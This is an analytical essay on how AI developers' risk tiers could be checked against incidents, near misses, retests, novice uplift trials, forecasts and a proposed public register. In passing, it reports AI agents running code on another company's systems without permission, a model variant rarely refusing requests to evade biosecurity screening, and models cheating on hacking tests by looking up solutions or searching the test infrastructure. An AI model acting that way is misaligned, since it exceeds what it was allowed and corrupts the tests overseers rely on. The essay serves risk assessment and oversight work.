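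The incident counts also depend partly on how thoroughly each developer searched. Eight of the nine incidents became public between July and September 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure led at least one other developer to search its records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A developer with no incidents in the table may have safer models, or it may not have searched. Claude's six incidents partly reflect Anthropic's unusually wide search, and they don't show that its models are more dangerous than competitors' models.

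The incidents are also less independent than they look. Anthropic's four came from tests by a single partner, and each involved a connection that should have been closed, so an analyst could reasonably count them as one failure of test design. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on one type of hacking challenge rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, so a comparison between models from 2025 and 2026 would mostly measure progress in capabilities.

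During the attack, Sol agents ran code on another company's systems without permission, which is some evidence that High describes a real danger. Unreleased models can cause serious incidents before anyone outside the company knows their tier. At least six of the nine incidents in the table happened with safeguards off or reduced, so safeguards can't have hidden the danger in those cases, as they might in a backtest of commercial products. These six are rare direct evidence of inherent risk, though only for accidents during tests. Only the espionage campaign involved criminals or spies, who are the main concern of OpenAI's cyber tiers.

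OpenAI could make its part of the table much more informative by publishing how many agents it launched on each model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and 5% on Sol. If OpenAI launched equal numbers on each, agents on the research model were about 19 times as likely to join the attack, but if Sol accounted for only 5% of the agents launched on the two models, agents on either model were equally likely to join.

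## Evidence that does not wait for a catastrophe

Nine cyber incidents are too few to test OpenAI's tiers, and there are even fewer biological incidents. More catastrophes would give us enough data to test them, but the tiers exist to prevent catastrophes. Analysts therefore have to use substitutes, such as near misses, repeat tests, laboratory trials and forecasts. The value of a substitute depends on how closely it is linked to the harm, which we can judge by how much a different result should have changed our estimate of the risk.

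### Near misses and blocked attempts

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent near miss. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biological requests and also uses separate filters. In October 2026, SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters off, and the model rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

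How much this near miss matters depends on how good the filters are. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusals and filters each stop 95% of dangerous requests and fail independently. One dangerous request in 400 then gets through. Without the refusals, one in 20 does, so the residual risk is 20 times as high even though nobody has come to harm. If both layers tend to miss the same requests, losing one matters much less.

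Blocked attempts are more common than near misses but are less direct evidence of harm, because an analyst has to guess how many were real and how many would have succeeded. A register of minor break-ins could at least show how many blocked attempts and near misses occur for each successful break-in. But nobody could check that the same ratios hold for catastrophes, which may require skills that most attackers lack.

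### Testing the same model again

A capability tier describes what a model can do, so the most direct check is to test the same model a year later with the better tools and prompts developed since. Suppose a model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks at launch, and a year later it solves 21% with the old tools and 45% with new ones. The original testers missed more than half of what the model could do, and if 45% meets the description of a higher tier, the original tier was too low. Checking whether the original grading was lenient is a separate exercise that starts from the original evidence.

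The nearest published example is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, although it appeared only two months after the model and relied mainly on existing test scores. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them measuring exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

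Epoch could not confirm the other half of Anthropic's claim, about finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

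The review also explains why some people saw no leap. They had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, or had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. A later grader needs to know exactly which version the first grader tested.

Retesting can also lower a grade. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. When the models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of their passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. However, some models cheated by searching the test infrastructure for the answer, which is itself a sign of hacking ability.

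Safeguards need retesting too, because a residual-risk grade assigned at launch may go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

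Retesting provides strong evidence about capability but weaker evidence about harm. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet the release of GPT-5.5 led to no cyber catastrophe.

### Trials with novices in biology

Trials that measure how much a model helps people resemble real misuse more closely than tests of the model alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls the most realistic kind a threat simulation, in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack with and without the model.

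The difference matters because models do so well on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other half could use only the internet.

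Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so models may still have doubled the success rate. Other results suggested a smaller benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, against 55.3% of the others, and participants with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

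The trial is relevant to the precautionary biology ratings of 2025 because it used models from the same generation as those rated. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8× acceptable in its own trial with Claude Opus 4, and 2.62 is just below that. However, Anthropic scored written plans, not laboratory work, so the two scales may not match. The result makes it more likely that the ratings were unnecessary, but a backtest should still list them as unresolved.

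A newer analysis makes the result less reassuring about current models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chats. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most lacked the manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, about twice the rate in the original analysis. Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and the paper found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

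Models already helped novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions. Hong and colleagues saw no clear effect of experience on the cell task, but nearly all their participants had very little.

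Good trials are slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. METR points out that such studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. A quick trial, however, may tell us very little. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer asked a small number of novices to plan the reconstruction of one dangerous virus, with help from either its own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model offers material help to novices, though the sample was too small to rule that out.

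### Forecasts that someone can score

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results before they were known. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
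|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All these groups overestimated how much models would help, and the virologists overestimated it the most. The ranking of the groups is tentative because the groups were small and there was only one trial.

The survey also estimates how strongly such a trial predicts harm. Participants' median forecast was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift in the laboratory, with 25% succeeding with models and 5% without, the median forecast would roughly double, to 0.7%. The actual result lowered it only to 0.2%.

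Those are still opinions, and they varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters put the original risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's, though predicting a laboratory trial well doesn't prove that someone can predict outbreaks.

Developers could build a record in the same way, by forecasting events that resolve soon. Before each launch, a developer might state the chance that outside testers will get past a particular safeguard within 30 days. If it made 50 such forecasts of 20%, the testers should succeed in about ten cases. If they succeeded in 25, that would show that the developer trusts its safeguards too much, long before anyone could test its forecast of a catastrophe.

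### Several graders, one model

Bank supervisors can compare the probabilities of default that different banks assign to the same borrower. If one bank estimates 1% and another estimates 4%, at least one is wrong, and the supervisor knows this before the borrower misses a payment. Researchers at the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommended this kind of comparison as a complement to backtesting because defaults are scarce. They did not consider it a substitute, since banks can agree with one another and all be wrong.

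*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Anthropic, AISI and Epoch therefore agree that the model was a large advance in carrying out attacks. But Epoch's index uses AISI's results and some of Anthropic's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be.

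Banks' estimates are comparable because a probability of default means much the same thing at every bank. The organizations that assess AI models have no common unit. AISI reports how far a model got in an attack, Epoch reports how many months ahead of a trend a model is, and Anthropic has no cyber tier. Comparing their views would require asking each of them for the probability of the same event over the same period.

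### How severity scores for software flaws fared

Computer security has already faced this problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of each known software flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High and those from 9.0 are Critical. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes these scores. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that when a software maker gives no details about a flaw, the staff assume the worst and score it 10, much as AI developers do when they make a precautionary assignment.

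Companies can't fix every software flaw, and many used severity to decide which to fix first. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) checked how well that works, the way a bank checks its credit grades. They recorded the scores of about 192,000 flaws on 1 December 2022 and found that attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 of them, or about 4%, over the next 30 days.

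The researchers ranked the flaws by CVSS severity score and measured, across the whole ranking, what share of the top flaws attackers had targeted. CVSS scored 0.051, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.04.

Jacobs and colleagues had a replacement for this purpose, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Every day it gives each flaw a probability that someone will try to exploit it within 30 days. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) described the original version, which predicted exploitation over 12 months and fitted in a spreadsheet. Its developers later shortened the period to 30 days because companies plan their repairs about a month at a time. Version 3 scored 0.78 in the 2022 test.

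Version 3 was also well calibrated, since flaws with higher stated probabilities were attacked about as often as predicted. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none), was 0.016. Low scores are easy to get when attacks on any one flaw are rare, and a forecaster who said 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. A developer's tiny Brier score for catastrophes would be weak evidence of forecasting skill for the same reason.

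Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the next version with a policy of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more:

| | Severity of 7 or more | EPSS version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all flaws to fix | 50.7% | 6% |
| Share of those fixes that address a flaw attacked within 30 days | 6% | 47% |
| Share of attacked flaws that get fixed | 74.6% | About the same |

Across roughly 239,000 scored flaws, the severity policy would have required about 121,000 repairs and the other about 14,000, for nearly the same protection. Severity is a weak guide but better than chance, because fixing 50.7% of flaws at random would have covered only 50.7% of the attacked ones.

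EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for a random guess. Empirical Security evaluated its own model, but anyone can download the daily scores and compare them with later attacks.

Defenders of CVSS can fairly reply that it was never presented as a way to predict attacks. NVD states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and the published scores cover only the fixed features of a flaw, not changing threats. But this does little to excuse the companies that used CVSS to rank risk. Scores from different systems can also differ without any of them being wrong, because the systems measure different things. EPSS, for example, estimates how likely an attack is but not how much damage it would do. *Conflicting Scores,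 Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four systems on 600 Microsoft flaws, and only five flaws made the top 100 in all four, according to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026).

OpenAI could make the same defence of High and Critical, which describe capability and don't forecast incidents. When severity scores turned out to predict attacks badly, security researchers kept them and added a probability alongside. AI developers could do that too, but they can't match the amount of data. EPSS learns from about 12,000 attacked flaws a month, partly because it counts every recorded attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds or the target has the flaw. AI developers could likewise count blocked attempts, provided they described the result as a forecast of attempts and not of harm.

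### A minimal public register

Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks they studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Companies could state this limit in a short public register, and its dated entries would show when their standards changed. The last column shows an invented entry.

| Field | What the keeper records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | Model M, version 2 |
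| Date | Day of the rating | 1 March 2027 |
| Tier | Tier, area and edition of the framework; demonstrated or precautionary | High in cyber, 2026 edition, precautionary |
| Evidence | Test scores, tools, and whether anyone checked for cheating | 30% on test A, checked |
| Inherent risk | Probability range and period, without safeguards | 10–30% chance of an incident costing over $10 million within 12 months |
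| Residual risk | The same event and period, with safeguards | 1–4% |
| Safeguards | Each measure and the date of every change | Refusals, filters; filters tightened 9 June |
| Exposure | Agent runs, users and time, with internal use separate | 100–300 million runs outside, 1–3 million inside |
| Incidents | Severity and dated findings on the cause; near misses and blocked attempts apart | None over $10 million, 1 smaller, 3 near misses |
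| Later regrading | Date, grader, tools and result | March 2028, outside grader, still High |

The entry should begin when a developer first lets a model use tools internally, because unreleased models were involved in at least four of the nine cyber incidents. The keeper should add dated corrections and never overwrite the original.

Such a register could soon refute some claims. Suppose it held 30 entries with a residual risk of 1–4%, like the one for Model M. Even at 4%, the chance of four or more incidents within the year would be only 3% if the models failed independently, so four incidents would show that the stated range was too low. A year without incidents would prove little, but the regrading column would still gain data.

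An outsider could start on the public columns now, since OpenAI already publishes tiers and test results. FIRST, the nonprofit association of security teams that manages CVSS, is the natural model for a permanent keeper. More than 170 experts from companies, universities and governments take part in its EPSS group. A government body such as AISI could get confidential figures more easily, but it also grades models, and one of the nine incidents happened during its own test. It would be better as a contributor than as the keeper. An industry association would have the data, but it would also have the strongest reason to leave some of it out.

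### Secrecy, liability and gaming

Developers will object that exposure figures are trade secrets and that detailed evidence could help attackers. The register's keeper could withhold exact figures and publish ranges, and could describe a dangerous test without reproducing the answers. EPSS has a similar arrangement, in which security companies share private data on attacks with the people who run it, who publish only the scores. Outsiders would have to trust the keeper's totals, though an independent audit would reduce this problem.

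A company that publishes a 4% chance of serious harm may expect that number to be used against it in court. If judges treated it as an admission, lawyers would advise companies not to publish forecasts. Heavier liability for wrong forecasts could also lead companies to overstate every risk, as rating agencies seem to have done with bonds after Dodd-Frank. Legislators could bar the use of honest forecasts as evidence of fault and penalise missing or falsified forecasts instead. Companies would remain liable for the harm itself.

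A developer could game the register most simply by stating a range of 0–100%, which can never be wrong. The keeper can prevent this by scoring each range by whichever end does worse. If no incident happens, a range of 1–4% gets a Brier score of 0.0016, while 0–100% gets 1, the worst possible score. A developer that always said 50% to be safe would get 0.25. To stop developers from diluting their record with dozens of nearly identical versions, the keeper can count each family of models once.

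Developers could also keep a clean record by not looking for incidents. Outside testers could measure how many incidents developers catch by staging harmless ones without telling the staff who monitor the models. If a developer notices six out of ten staged incidents and has recorded 12 real ones, the true number is probably nearer 20. It could be higher still if real attackers hide better than testers do.
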